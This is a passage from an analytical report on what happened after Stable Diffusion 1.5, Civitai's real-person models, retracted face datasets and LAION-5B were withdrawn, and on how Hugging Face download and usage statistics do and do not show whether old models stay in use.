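The IEEE Spectrum article, by contrast, described the removal as a victory that came "seemingly in response to our questions". David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had contacted Runway about the model only days earlier. The timing makes it plausible that the questions at least hastened the decision. But the article was written by people who had campaigned for the removal and had no inside knowledge of it, and Runway may well have planned to retire the two-year-old model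 anyway.

Runway said it had retired Stable Diffusion 1.5 because it no longer maintained the model. Whether or not this was the full explanation, it did not prevent other users from uploading the same files to Hugging Face, and the licence allowed them to do so. If Hugging Face had banned the model because of its training data, the ban would logically have applied to every copy on the site.

At least two mirrors soon appeared on Hugging Face. One was *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive*, from Comfy Org, the organisation behind ComfyUI, a popular program for running image generators. It contains the model as a single 4.27 GB file and a compressed version half that size. A copy of its description, Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, calls the mirror an archival re-upload made because Runway had taken down the original page, and warns that the model is several major generations behind. PromptLayer's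 *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive* describes the larger file as hash-identical to the original, meaning that it is exactly the file Runway published.

The second mirror came from an account set up for the purpose, which describes its interest as "Legacy deprecated Stable Diffusion models". Hugging Face's *SD v1.5* shows that the account last updated its copy of the main model on 7 September 2024, so the mirror was up within nine days of the removal. The account also offers the companion model for filling in parts of a picture. The main model keeps the name it had on Runway's page, so a programmer whose software had stopped working could repair it by replacing "runwayml" in the address with the new account's name, "stable-diffusion-v1-5". The mirror was soon being downloaded millions of times a month.

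Civitai kept hosting 1.5 and hundreds of its derivatives. According to the IEEE Spectrum article, a spokesperson said that Civitai did not know what data 1.5 had been trained on and would take the model down only if there was evidence of misuse. By then, Thiel's study, which singled out both the model and Civitai, had been public for eight months. Civitai had also signed a set of child-safety principles that April, along with nine other companies including Stability, Google and OpenAI.

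The takedown broke programs that fetched the model from Runway's address until somebody changed them, and some were probably never repaired. A newcomer who followed an old guide would have found a dead link. But a search on the same site led to an identical file, so the removal delayed most people by a few minutes. LAION released its cleaned-up dataset the day after Runway's removal. Thiel responded by asking that the "tainted models" that could still produce abuse images be withdrawn next. More than a year later, *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) reported that many older models trained without such filtering were still readily available.

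### The filtered versions lose their official pages too

Stability AI later withdrew the 2.x versions as well. Its *stable-diffusion-2-1* was still online in September 2025, with more than 4,000 likes. After that, people who tried to download 2.0, 2.1 and their companion models from Stability's account began to get "not found" errors.

lzwjava's *Stability AI Removed Stable Diffusion Repository* says that Stability wanted to consolidate its models and prepare for European Union AI Act requirements that take effect in 2026. This explanation is unconfirmed, because an AI system wrote the page and it refers to a statement by Stability without reproducing it. If it is right, a law intended to make AI safer contributed to the withdrawal of a filtered model after its unfiltered predecessor was already available from new hosts.

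The removal affected people whose work had nothing to do with explicit images. In a discussion headed *Repository Not Found for url*, students on an online course reported that an exercise on inspecting food quality no longer worked. The program had found no saved copy of the 2.0 base model and tried Stability's page instead. Students who already had the files on disk would not have noticed the change.

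Users posted mirrors of 2.1, as they had with 1.5. One on Hugging Face reproduces the original model card, including its account of the filter. In a forum thread titled *Stable Diffusion 2.1*, a user who missed that version's colours and less polished look asked whether anyone could restore a "clean, unfiltered version". Another user replied with a list of mirrors. Stability had filtered the training data of every 2.x version, so the first user was either asking for a model that had never existed or had forgotten why 2.1 was unpopular.

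From August 2024 until Stability withdrew Stable Diffusion 2.1, users could download that filtered version from its developer but had to get 1.5 from copies uploaded by volunteers. This gave anyone who preferred an official source a reason to choose 2.1. Now that volunteers host both, 2.1 has lost that advantage, and 1.5 has far more add-ons.

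## Other withdrawn models and datasets

Volunteers put Stable Diffusion 1.5 back on Hugging Face within nine days of its removal in August 2024. But it was one of the most popular image generators in the world, and few people would do the same for most of the files on a hub. In 2025 Civitai deleted tens of thousands of small, obscure models at once, and a journalist later traced some of the copies. People have been withdrawing datasets for longer than models, and researchers have counted how often two of those datasets were used after they were withdrawn.

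### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Most of the models Civitai deleted were adapters, small files that change the images a checkpoint generates. The most common type is the LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A hobbyist trains one on a small collection of pictures, often of a single celebrity, and anyone who loads it with a compatible checkpoint can make new pictures of the same subject.

Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, analysed the records of 221,304 adapters on Civitai as of January 2025. Of these, 33,804 (about 15%) carried the site's "person of interest" flag, which marks models of identifiable people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) reports a similar total from a search for the label "celebrity", with about 34,000 models from 2,804 uploaders. Almost half of those uploaders had shared only one model, so the others had shared about 23 each on average.

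Civitai announced in *Policy Update* (2025), on 22 May 2025, that it would remove all models and images based on real people, however innocent. Civitai said it needed the change to continue talks with payment companies and had to finish within the week. Maiberg (2025), in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, reported that Civitai also cited new AI regulation in the United States and Europe. Maiberg expected the ban to significantly hamper the making of nonconsensual AI pornography, "at least temporarily".

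Civitai users had begun organising an archive on Discord before the deletions, earlier in May, when the company first signalled that its rules would change. Civitai then let uploaders keep access to their own files for a short period. By mid-July the archive's Discord channel had hundreds of members, some of whom were sharing a program that moved models from Civitai to Hugging Face in batches.

404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how its reporter traced the copies. Wagner and Cetinic supplied a list of at least 50,000 deleted models, with each file's hash, a fingerprint computed from its contents. The volunteers had given their uploads names such as "LORA" or "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would have found nothing. But they had also built a website where a visitor could enter a model's old name, old address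 or hash and get a link to the copy. The reporter looked up models from the list on that site and found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face.

The search found about one in ten, but the true share of survivors must be higher because the search could not find files on private drives or copies that the archivists had not listed. An adapter with 100,000 downloads also counts the same as one with ten. If volunteers saved the popular models first, the surviving tenth could account for much more than a tenth of the earlier use.

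People who cannot find an adapter can train a replacement. Wagner and Cetinic describe programs with graphical interfaces that let users without advanced technical skills train their own. Someone who wants pictures of a particular actress can train a new adapter on photographs of her, as long as they still have a checkpoint to build on. This takes more time and effort than downloading one, which may deter someone who is only curious.

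### How Hugging Face responded

Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions. Its rules banned sexual content made without explicit consent, but did not explicitly ban models of real people, which can also be used for satire. Two of the copies were models of Vladimir Putin, but the vast majority were of female celebrities.

The models were still up more than a week later, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. Transformer found dozens with explicitly pornographic file names and at least one that sexualised a teenage-looking likeness of an actress. That model had been on Hugging Face for almost five months, since well before Civitai announced its ban. A Hugging Face spokesperson asked people to report any such content they knew of.

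Transformer sent Hugging Face the addresses of all the models it had reviewed. By 24 July Hugging Face had removed some but not all of them. It had not banned the most prolific uploaders, and Transformer quickly found many more models of the same kind on their accounts. A few users appeared to have uploaded much of the collection, so closing their accounts would probably have removed far more models than acting on Transformer's list.

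Other hubs faced similar financial pressure. Tensor.Art, another site for sharing image models, "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models, and 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* described the people who make such models as running out of easy places to host them. Hugging Face became more important to the archivists as these alternatives closed.

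In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight hubs for image models openly advertised for something that at least one major hub prohibits or restricts. Under this broad definition, they had found 23,947 models by the end of May 2026, counting each version and each copy separately. About three-quarters were for sexual or nude images, and over a third infringed intellectual property, for example by copying characters. CivArchive, an index set up to preserve access to models that Civitai and other hubs remove, listed 8,318 of the models. It publishes no content policy and relies mainly on Hugging Face to store its files.

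Wang and colleagues traced CivArchive's links to 3,820 files in 942 Hugging Face folders, which belonged to only 424 accounts. Two of the folders contained the same 9,982 files, so deleting one folder would have removed none of those files from circulation. Four-fifths of the folders had no description or an empty one. Hugging Face relies heavily on users to report violations, and a user who finds an unlabelled file has little reason to report it.

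A rule change may quickly set off copying. Civitai tightened its content rules on 23 April 2025, a month before it banned models of real people. In April, CivArchive gained more models of real people than all the other hubs combined, and 79% of those additions date from 24 April. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers may have moved their models in response. But a bulk import by CivArchive's volunteers could also explain those dates, and developers kept publishing such models on Civitai, adding 451 in April and 446 in May.

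### Two retracted face datasets

Nobody can recall a dataset from the people who have downloaded it, and other researchers crop, clean and relabel datasets much as hobbyists modify models. But researchers usually name the data they use in academic papers, which makes continued use easier to count than it is for models.

*Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) examines two datasets that their creators took down in April 2019. Microsoft researchers had published MS-Celeb-1M, about 10 million pictures of faces, for training face recognition. DukeMTMC was made from video of people on Duke University's campus and was used to test software that follows a person from one camera to the next. Critics had pointed out that the people in the pictures had not consented, and that companies with ties to mass surveillance were using both datasets.

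Peng and colleagues first listed each dataset's derivatives, including modified datasets and models trained on the images. They then collected papers that cited the original or one of its better-known derivatives, about 1,400 for each dataset, and sampled 20% of them, spread across publication years. One of them read the sampled papers and recorded whether each had used the data, and in which form. They also searched for copies still online.

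| | DukeMTMC | MS-Celeb-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in sampled papers from 2020 | 73 | 54 |
| Through the original dataset | 1 | 11 |
| Through modified datasets | 72 | 17 |
| Through models trained on it | 0 | 26 |
| Original still online elsewhere | Not found | Yes, on two sites |
| Modified datasets still online | 2 | 5 |
| GitHub projects still offering trained models | 0 | 20 |

Multiplying by five gives roughly 365 uses of DukeMTMC and 270 of MS-Celeb-1M in papers from 2020. These are underestimates, because the list of derivatives was incomplete and the count excludes companies and governments that do not publish their work.

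As far as Peng and colleagues could tell, the original DukeMTMC had disappeared from the internet. Its data still appeared in more of the sampled papers than MS-Celeb-1M, whose original anyone could still download. Most researchers had not needed the original DukeMTMC, because 63 of the 73 uses were of DukeMTMC-ReID, a cropped version made for a slightly different task, which stayed online. If users of an image generator mostly run derivatives, removing the base model from every hub could affect them just as little.

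Some of the 2020 papers probably describe work that began before April 2019 or was already under review by then, so the figures do not show that 127 research teams ignored a retraction. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this, but still conclude that the retractions did not have the effect one might have hoped for.

The creators of MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC also gave users little reason to stop using the data, and neither asked them to. Microsoft told a newspaper that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised in the student newspaper for breaking the university's research rules, but the dataset's website simply went offline. The creators of Tiny Images, another retracted dataset, did ask people to stop using it and delete their copies, but Peng and colleagues did not measure whether that worked better.

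Some people had a defensible reason to keep using withdrawn data. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) examined whether face recognition identifies people more easily when their pictures are in its training data, a question that matters to anyone whose photographs ended up in MS-Celeb-1M. Its experiments used a cleaned version of that dataset, which a group at Imperial College London still offered after Microsoft withdrew the original. The paper mentions the withdrawal and explains that a realistic test needed a large dataset of this kind.

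Use of MS-Celeb-1M may have fallen later. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) reports that a search in December 2022 found only four GitHub projects using the dataset, compared with the 21 that Peng and colleagues had found. But Peng and colleagues followed links from research papers, while the later search used Google with the dataset's name and "GitHub" as search terms. This difference in method could easily explain much of the gap.

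Luccioni, Corry and colleagues (2022), in *Caring for Datasets*, identified several datasets that kept circulating after their creators deprecated them, and noted that the field had no standard procedure for withdrawing a dataset. Academic journals have a procedure for retracting papers, but copies of a retracted paper can lack the retraction notice. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) estimates that about a third of 38,422 retracted papers were in a collection of scientific texts used to train AI. For 79% of the retracted papers in a checked sample, the collection contained no indication of the retraction.

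### LAION-5B and its cleaned replacement

LAION took LAION-5B offline in December 2023, after Thiel found links to suspected child abuse images in it, and published a cleaned version on 30 August 2024. According to ABC News, LAION worked with Stanford and with anti-abuse organisations in Canada and the United Kingdom, and deleted more than 2,000 links. Thiel praised the improvements.

LAION deleted fewer than one in two million of the index's entries. Researchers who switched to the cleaned version lost nothing of legitimate value, unlike many users who moved from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 2.0. Among law-abiding users, the cleaned LAION-5B was therefore much more likely to replace its predecessor than Stable Diffusion 2.0 was. But LAION offered no replacement for the first eight months, so anyone who needed the index during that time had to use an old copy or do without.

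Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* reports that a search of LAION's own datasets on Hugging Face found no trace of the original LAION-5B, but a wider search of the site found an apparent copy on another user's page. Anyone with an account and a confirmed email address could get it. Thorn notified Hugging Face, which filed a report on the page and told the user how to comply with its rules. Access to the dataset was then disabled.

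Unlike model weights, old copies of LAION-5B also degrade over time, because fewer of their links work as websites close or delete images.

### What the takedowns achieved

| Withdrawn | By whom, and the stated or likely reason | Copies found | Later use | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models of real people, May 2025 | Civitai, citing payment companies and new regulation | More than 5,000 on Hugging Face within two months | Not measured | None from Civitai, but users can train new ones |
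| DukeMTMC, April 2019 | Its creators, who had broken university research rules | Two modified datasets | 73 uses in a sample of 2020 papers | Modified versions by other researchers |
| MS-Celeb-1M, April 2019 | Microsoft, which said the challenge was over, after criticism over privacy | The original, five modified datasets and 20 projects with trained models | 54 uses in a sample of 2020 papers | Cleaned versions by other researchers |
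| LAION-5B, December 2023 | LAION, after the Stanford study | One apparent copy on Hugging Face, later disabled | Not measured | Cleaned version after eight months |

Every withdrawal closed the official source and often took down the licence and documentation hosted on the same page. After the two face datasets went offline, Peng and colleagues could find the licence for MS-Celeb-1M only in a web archive. Many of the Civitai copies are also in folders with no description. Someone who finds such a file may not know what it is, who made it or why the original publisher removed it.

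Civitai's ban made the banned models harder to find. Before May 2025, a visitor could search the site for a celebrity's name. After that, they had to know about a separate archive, look the model up there and follow a link to an anonymous file. The extra effort probably deterred casual users more than committed ones, as Bengio and colleagues expect of takedowns in general. Nobody in these reports measured either group, however.

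The effect of a takedown also depended on the hub that held the copies. Hugging Face dealt with Thorn's report on LAION-5B but left many of the Civitai models up, even after journalists told it about them. One recognisable dataset on one page is much easier to handle than thousands of disguised files, and the legal risk of hosting links to child abuse images is far clearer. Wang and colleagues recommend that hubs share the hashes of models they have removed, so that others can recognise a re-upload whatever its name. This would catch exact copies like the ones 404 Media traced, but not files that an uploader had slightly changed.

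None of these reports describes a popular program that stopped using a withdrawn model or dataset. The software that broke when Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 needed only a new address for the model.

### Missing removals and missing comparisons

These cases probably make takedowns look less effective than they are. A journalist can write about 5,000 models that reappeared, but cannot easily investigate the other 45,000 or so on the list. Some are presumably on private drives or on sites nobody checked. Others may be gone for good, especially adapters that few people downloaded.

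The same gap affects a figure in Wang and colleagues' study, which found that 997 of the models listed on CivArchive, or 12%, were still available there after Civitai had removed them. The 12% is a share of the models in the archive, so calculating a survival rate would require knowing how many comparable models Civitai removed. The rate would be about 50% if Civitai had removed 2,000 and about 5% if it had removed 20,000. The study does not include models that vanished completely.

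Comparing counts from before and after a ban can instead overstate its effect. Wang and colleagues found only 935 models advertised for making images of real people across all eight hubs, while Wagner and Cetinic had counted 33,804 on Civitai alone before the ban. Some of the difference may be a real fall. But Wagner and Cetinic could use Civitai's own flag, whereas Wang and colleagues searched for a few keywords in each category and would have missed most models that carried only a person's name.

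Even a complete list of surviving copies would not show how much people would have used a model if nobody had withdrawn it. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, show one way to estimate this, although they studied images instead of models. MrDeepfakes, one of the best-known sites for sexual deepfakes, closed in early May 2025 after a service provider dropped it. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish such images without consent. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro examined whether activity on three other sites then rose or fell.

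They collected weekly counts of posts from November 2024 to September 2025. On each site, they compared the deepfake sections with sections for other pornography, which the closure should not have affected directly. They used data from the weeks before the two events to work out how activity in the other sections predicted activity in the deepfake sections, and then estimated how many deepfake posts would have appeared afterwards without the events. This method, called a synthetic control, accounts for changes that affect a whole site, such as a seasonal rise in traffic.

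Deepfake activity on all three sites stayed at or above the estimate, and the increases lasted. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the closure and the new law mainly moved activity elsewhere. The result is good evidence against a general collapse, but the total may still have fallen, because MrDeepfakes could have lost more posts than the three sites gained, and the comparison does not subtract that loss. On one of the sites, activity had started to rise before either event.

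Civitai banned models of real people in the same month, so the later weeks of the study also cover that ban. If the loss of Civitai's adapters had sharply reduced the supply of new deepfakes, posting on these sites should have fallen, but it did not. The closure of MrDeepfakes may have hidden a smaller effect by sending its users to the same three sites. People who had saved their adapters before the ban could also have kept using them to make pictures. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know which models produced the images.

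## What download and usage records show

Download records cover hundreds of thousands of models, and Hugging Face's go back to 2020. They can show whether people and programs still download an old version years after better ones have come out, but they can't identify the model behind a particular image. Researchers have also measured how long people discuss a model and how long scientists use one. The results seem to conflict. Some suggest that people lose interest in a model within weeks, while others show models from 2022 or earlier among the most downloaded in 2026.

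### How Hugging Face counts a download

Hugging Face measures a model's downloads by counting requests for only certain files, because counting every file would inflate the totals of models that come in many parts. By default, it counts requests for a small file that describes the model's structure. For image generators that work with its diffusers software library, it counts requests for the index file that the library reads first and for a weights file at the top level of the folder, which people download by hand for use in other programs.

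Hugging Face counts two types of request as downloads: GET requests, which fetch a file, and HEAD requests, which return only information about it, such as its size or whether it has changed. A program that goes online to check that its saved copy is current can therefore add to the total without transferring any weights, but the same program adds nothing when it runs offline.

Suppose 10,000 artists downloaded an old image generator two years ago and run it every day from their own disks, without contacting the hub. They add nothing to this month's download count. A software company uses another old model to test its product every night on 200 temporary machines, each of which starts with an empty disk and has to download the model again. The company adds 6,000 downloads in a 30-day month, though nobody looks at the model's output. Anyone comparing the two counts would conclude that the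 artists' model was no longer used and the company's was widely used.

Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* notes that the public figures also count repeat downloads by the same user. Organisations on the most expensive plan can buy more detailed logs, but only for models they published themselves. Anyone tracking another publisher's model over time has to record its public total regularly and subtract each total from the next.

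Even all-time download totals, which should never fall, can be wrong. In June 2026 a user tracking several models posted *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* on Hugging Face's forum. The total for one of Alibaba's Qwen models had fallen from 19.7 million to 18.0 million in five days, and the total for a new DeepSeek model had fallen by about 10%. A Hugging Face employee replied that this was a known issue and that the team was working on it.

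Hugging Face's figures also cover only its own traffic. According to TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model*, Hugging Face acknowledges that they leave out private deployments, use through online services and models obtained elsewhere. This is a serious gap for Stable Diffusion 1.5, because people can also get it from Civitai.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5 in the download records

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, used much better data than is publicly available. Several of them work at Hugging Face, and they used its internal logs of weekly downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted each user at most once a day and left out models with fewer than 200 total downloads. The remaining 851,000 of the hub's 1.88 million models accounted for 97.6% of all downloads.

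They still found a disproportionate number of downloads for models from before 2023, which they attributed to outdated software that keeps loading models without any meaningful use. Their example is vLLM, a program for running language models. Its automated tests download OPT-125M, a small model Meta released in 2022 that hardly anyone now uses for anything else.

To filter out such traffic, Longpre and colleagues counted a download only if the model had been created on the hub within the previous year. They reasoned that a better or more efficient model usually appears well within that time. The filter may work for identifying which new models are becoming popular, but it makes the rankings a poor guide to superseded ones, because it discards the downloads of someone who deliberately chooses a three-year-old model along with those of a forgotten test program.

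Even so, a model from 2022 came second in their ranking of models created between August 2024 and August 2025. The six leading entries were:

| Name on Hugging Face | Share of downloads | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.8% | Language model from DeepSeek |
| stable-diffusion-v1-5 | 2.4% | Copy of the 2022 image generator |
| flux_text_encoders | 1.2% | Components for the image generator Flux |
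| Wan_2.1_ComfyUI_repackaged | 1.2% | Video generator repackaged for ComfyUI |
| stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive | 1.1% | Copy of the 2022 image generator |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct-q4f16_1-MLC | 1.0% | Compressed version of a Meta language model |

The two Stable Diffusion entries are almost certainly the mirrors that appeared after Runway removed its page on 29 August 2024. Their names match the mirrors from the volunteer account and Comfy Org. They can't be Runway's original, which dated from October 2022 and was too old for this ranking. Longpre and colleagues also kept only models still public when they collected their data, which excluded Runway's page from the study.

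Together the two mirrors received 3.5% of the downloads in the ranking, more than DeepSeek-R1. The ranking excluded every model whose page was more than a year old, so it cannot establish that Stable Diffusion 1.5 was the most popular open-weight model of that year. SDXL, its main rival among Stability's own models, was excluded because it came out in July 2023.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 qualified for the ranking only because someone had uploaded it again. Under the one-year rule, downloads from Runway's page would have stopped counting in October 2023, although programs and people were still requesting the model more than 6 million times a month the following summer. The new pages started another one-year period in September 2024. Without them, the model would have been missing from the ranking even if Runway had left its page up, however many people downloaded it.

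The mirrors probably receive automated traffic as well. Once developers had pointed their tools at a mirror, every automated test and fresh installation of those tools could add to its count. The one-year filter can't remove these requests, because the mirror's page is new. Counting each user once a day limits how much repeated requests from one machine add to the count, but a company that rents hundreds of temporary machines may still look like hundreds of users.

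The takedown would also have stopped automated downloads by old programs that nobody updated. Anything that now fetches the model from a mirror uses an address somebody chose after the removal. Downloads from the mirrors are therefore better evidence of continuing interest than the same number from Runway's page would have been. But one developer who edits a popular tool can redirect thousands of machines, so the figures show that people still maintain software for Stable Diffusion 1.5, but not how many people use it.

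Longpre and colleagues left out deleted models, so their data can't be used to estimate how much the takedown reduced downloads. That estimate would require weekly figures for Runway's page up to the end of August 2024 and for the mirrors afterwards. Hugging Face's internal logs may still contain them. The 6 million monthly requests reported before the removal can't serve as the starting point, because that figure includes repeat requests that Longpre and colleagues would have excluded.

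The same decision affects their results for earlier years. They report that downloads of image generators rose from under 1% of the total to about 20% after Stable Diffusion came out, but their data do not include the page from which most people were downloading version 1.5.

### How long people discuss a model

Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025), in *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, looked at conversations instead of downloads. Each model on Hugging Face has a tab where people can ask questions or propose changes to the files. Choksi and colleagues collected the records of 1.12 million models from May 2022 to December 2024. Only about 95,000 models, or 8.5%, had any comments or proposed changes.

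On average, activity on a model lasted 43 days and involved only two participants. Choksi and colleagues also examined models with at least 100 days of activity, counting days from each model's first comment. The numbers of comments and contributors peaked early, fell sharply over about the first 50 days, and then stayed low.

Almost all the models with large communities also lost participants over time, and the decline tended to be more consistent in larger communities. Choksi and colleagues contrast this with ordinary open-source software, where a popular project usually keeps its core contributors for years. Programmers can keep improving shared code, but outsiders can do little to improve a finished set of weights beyond correcting its documentation.

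The people who left had often moved to a newer model. Among models built for MLX, Apple's software for running AI on its own computers, discussion of one release died down just as many people began discussing the next. Choksi and colleagues found similar patterns among models tagged for making images from text and those tagged "Not-For-All-Audiences", a label for adult or otherwise sensitive material. Even users interested in that kind of material, then, often turned their attention to new releases, though they may have kept using the old ones too.

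Six weeks of discussion can't show how long people used a model. Many of the comments came from people who were having trouble getting a model to run. Once they get an answer, they can use the model for years without posting again, and newcomers can read the old answers. Discussion may therefore end because a model has become easy to use.

A few models kept attracting contributors week after week. Choksi and colleagues added up each model's weekly contributor counts, so ten people who contributed in each of ten weeks counted for more than 50 who contributed once. Stable Diffusion 1.4, the immediate predecessor of 1.5, had one of the highest totals, as did OrangeMix, a Stable Diffusion derivative for drawing anime. Version 1.5 is not on the list, possibly because Runway had removed its page by the time data collection ended in December 2024.

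### How long scientists use a language model

Scientists usually name the models they use, so their papers can be used to track actual use over several years. In *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, Trišović (2026) examined 62 language models released between 2019 and 2023 and about 108,500 papers that cited them. Because many papers mention a model only as background, Trišović used another language model to identify, from the sentences around each citation, the papers whose researchers had used the cited model. There were about 22,500 such papers.

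For each model, Trišović fitted a curve to the number of papers that used it each year and took two measures from the curve. The time to peak is the number of years from release until use is highest. The lifespan is how long yearly use stays above half its highest level. For example, if a model's use peaks at 400 papers a year, its lifespan is the time it spends above 200.

Use of most models rose, peaked and fell, and newer models went through this cycle faster. Models released in 2019 peaked after 4.0 years on average, and those released in 2023 after 1.5 years. With each later year of release, the time to peak was 27% shorter and the lifespan 23% shorter. If the 23% decline held throughout, a model from 2023 would last about 35% as long as one from 2019 (0.77⁴ ≈ 0.35).

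Part of this trend may come from the shorter record for newer models. The data end in 2025, so a model released in 2023 could not show a four-year climb, and Trišović left out models whose use was still rising. When Trišović repeated the analysis using only models with at least four years of data, the time to peak still fell with each release year, but by 18% instead of 27%. Newer models seem to peak sooner, but the 27% figure probably overstates how much sooner.

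The study also cannot show whether open weights keep a model in use for longer, because almost all the models in the sample had open weights, leaving too few closed ones for a useful comparison. In principle, open weights should prolong use, because nobody else can withdraw a researcher's own copy.

Trišović compared the use of 26 models released before 2022 with each model's own peak year. In 2025, nine were still above half their peak, and the other 17 had fallen below half. RoBERTa Large, which analyses text, was at 79% of its peak and OpenAI's GPT-2 was at 78%, although both came out in 2019 and far more capable models had long been available.

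GPT-2 is an especially useful case because it generates text, and OpenAI has since released many successors that are more capable. Researchers may still want a small model that they can run cheaply and whose internals they can study, or they may want to compare their results with earlier work. They may well use a newer model for everything else, so GPT-2's continued use in science doesn't mean that scientists are avoiding the successors' safeguards.

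Citations miss some uses. Trišović points out that researchers may stop citing a model once it has become a standard part of their software, so its measured lifespan can end while people are still running it. Scientists are also a small and unusual group of users, with professional reasons to try new models and to keep old ones.

### The most downloaded models of 2026

Hugging Face's *State of Open Models*, published on 14 August 2026, covers downloads in the first seven months of the year. None of the 25 most downloaded models was published in 2026, according to theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026*, an analyst's account of the figures. Thirteen of the 25 dated from 2022, according to news.baeke.info (2026), an AI-drafted news digest.

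Both findings partly reflect how the ranking works. A model released in June had only a few weeks to build up downloads, while a model from 2022 had the full seven months. Some of the 13 may also be even older than the ranking suggests. Longpre and colleagues explain that Hugging Face did not record when models were created before 2022, and a copy of its records contains no creation date earlier than 2 March 2022. A model uploaded in 2019 would appear to date from 2022.

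The clearest example of an old model that is still heavily downloaded is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which people and programs downloaded about 1.55 billion times in the seven months, or about 85 times per second. Friedman found in *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* that the model accounted for 9.1% of total downloads in a snapshot of the hub's 3,000 most downloaded models on 9 July 2026.

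It is an embedding model, which turns a piece of text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A company might use one to search its documents. The search program converts every document into numbers in advance, does the same for each question, and returns the documents whose numbers are closest to the question's. Someone looking for "holiday allowance" can then find a page that mentions only "annual leave".

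Small embedding models get many downloads partly because they are quick to fetch, so developers have little reason to stop a program from downloading one each time it starts on a new machine. Developers also build them into larger products, where they run unnoticed. Replacing one means converting every stored document again, because the numbers from two models are not comparable. If a product's search already works well enough, a slightly better model may not justify that work.

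According to theCUBE Research, models with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of all-time downloads among models whose size is listed. Models with more than 70 billion accounted for only 3% of downloads in 2026. These shares may not reflect use, because one download of a large model can supply a service with thousands of users, while one company's test machines may download a small model thousands of times.

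This ranking provides little evidence about whether safer successors replace older versions. Embedding models return numbers rather than text or images, so developers don't train them to refuse requests, and nobody keeps an old one to avoid a newer one's refusals. The continued use of all-MiniLM-L6-v2 shows only that a model can stay in heavy use for years because replacing it isn't worth the effort.

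The report also compared downloads with likes, which users give to models they want to recommend or remember. Only one model was in the top 25 for both. Likes went mostly to models with big launches, while downloads went mostly to older models that developers had built into their products. This helps explain why discussion of a model can die down in six weeks while its downloads continue for years.

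### Whether people still download Llama

Chat models would be a better test, because developers train them to refuse some requests and often change those safeguards between versions. Meta's Llama was once the leading family of open-weight language models, but far more developers have since turned to Qwen. eWeek's *Alibaba’s Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* gives Hugging Face's download figures for the first seven months of 2026: about 2.05 billion for Qwen, 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's.

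Meta's models were therefore still getting more than a million downloads a day after Qwen had overtaken them. However, Meta's total of 227 million downloads covers everything it has published, not just Llama, and some may come from automated tests that fetch Meta's OPT-125M. According to Constellation Research, the same report counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, 2.6 times the total for Meta and 4.7 times the total for Llama. That works out at about 58,000 for Meta and 32,000 for Llama, so a large share of the derivatives of Meta's models are not based on Llama.

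Meta's total could also be too low, because people can get Llama from other publishers. Meta requires users to accept a licence and provide personal details before they download Llama 3. Choksi and colleagues read the discussions on the page for one version and found dozens of complaints from people whom Meta had refused or who could not get past the form. Some users pointed them to copies that others had uploaded. The compressed version of Llama 3.2 in Longpre and colleagues' ranking also came from a publisher other than Meta.

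The download totals don't separate one Llama version from another either, so they show that Llama still has users but not how many people still download Llama 2, a 2023 release that Meta has replaced more than once. A researcher who found many Llama 2 downloads would still have to rule out automated tests and old product code before concluding that anyone preferred the earlier safeguards.

### Why most models fade and a few last

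The two sets of findings are easier to reconcile given that they weight models differently. Choksi and colleagues gave every discussed model equal weight, so a hobbyist's experiment with two comments affected their average as much as a famous model did. Download totals mostly reflect the few models that people and programs download most often. According to theCUBE Research, 1.5% of the models on Hugging Face receive 99.2% of the downloads, while 85.6% have been downloaded fewer than 200 times.

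The typical model falls out of use quickly, but most downloads go to models that have lasted. On a hypothetical hub with 1,000 models, people might abandon 985 within weeks and keep downloading the other 15 for years. Those 15 would then account for almost all downloads, even though almost all the models on the hub had been abandoned.

Superseded models that stay in use tend to have other people's work built around them, which makes switching harder. Developers have built all-MiniLM-L6-v2 into their search systems. Researchers compare new results with earlier ones from RoBERTa and GPT-2. Users have uploaded more than 110,000 derivatives of Stable Diffusion 1.x to Civitai alone.

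The reasons for the continued downloads of Stable Diffusion 1.5 are unclear. Its users may be avoiding the filters in later versions, as many said they were when version 2.0 came out. But people have kept using RoBERTa and all-MiniLM-L6-v2 for years without any filter to avoid, so add-ons and ready-made tools may also explain much of the demand for 1.5.

Researchers could separate these explanations by looking at which derivatives of 1.5 people still download. If the demand came mainly from people avoiding filters, downloads of explicit derivatives should have fallen less than downloads of landscape or architecture derivatives. If it came mainly from people using existing add-ons and tools, downloads of both groups should have fallen at similar rates. Civitai would be the best place to check because users there label derivatives by subject.

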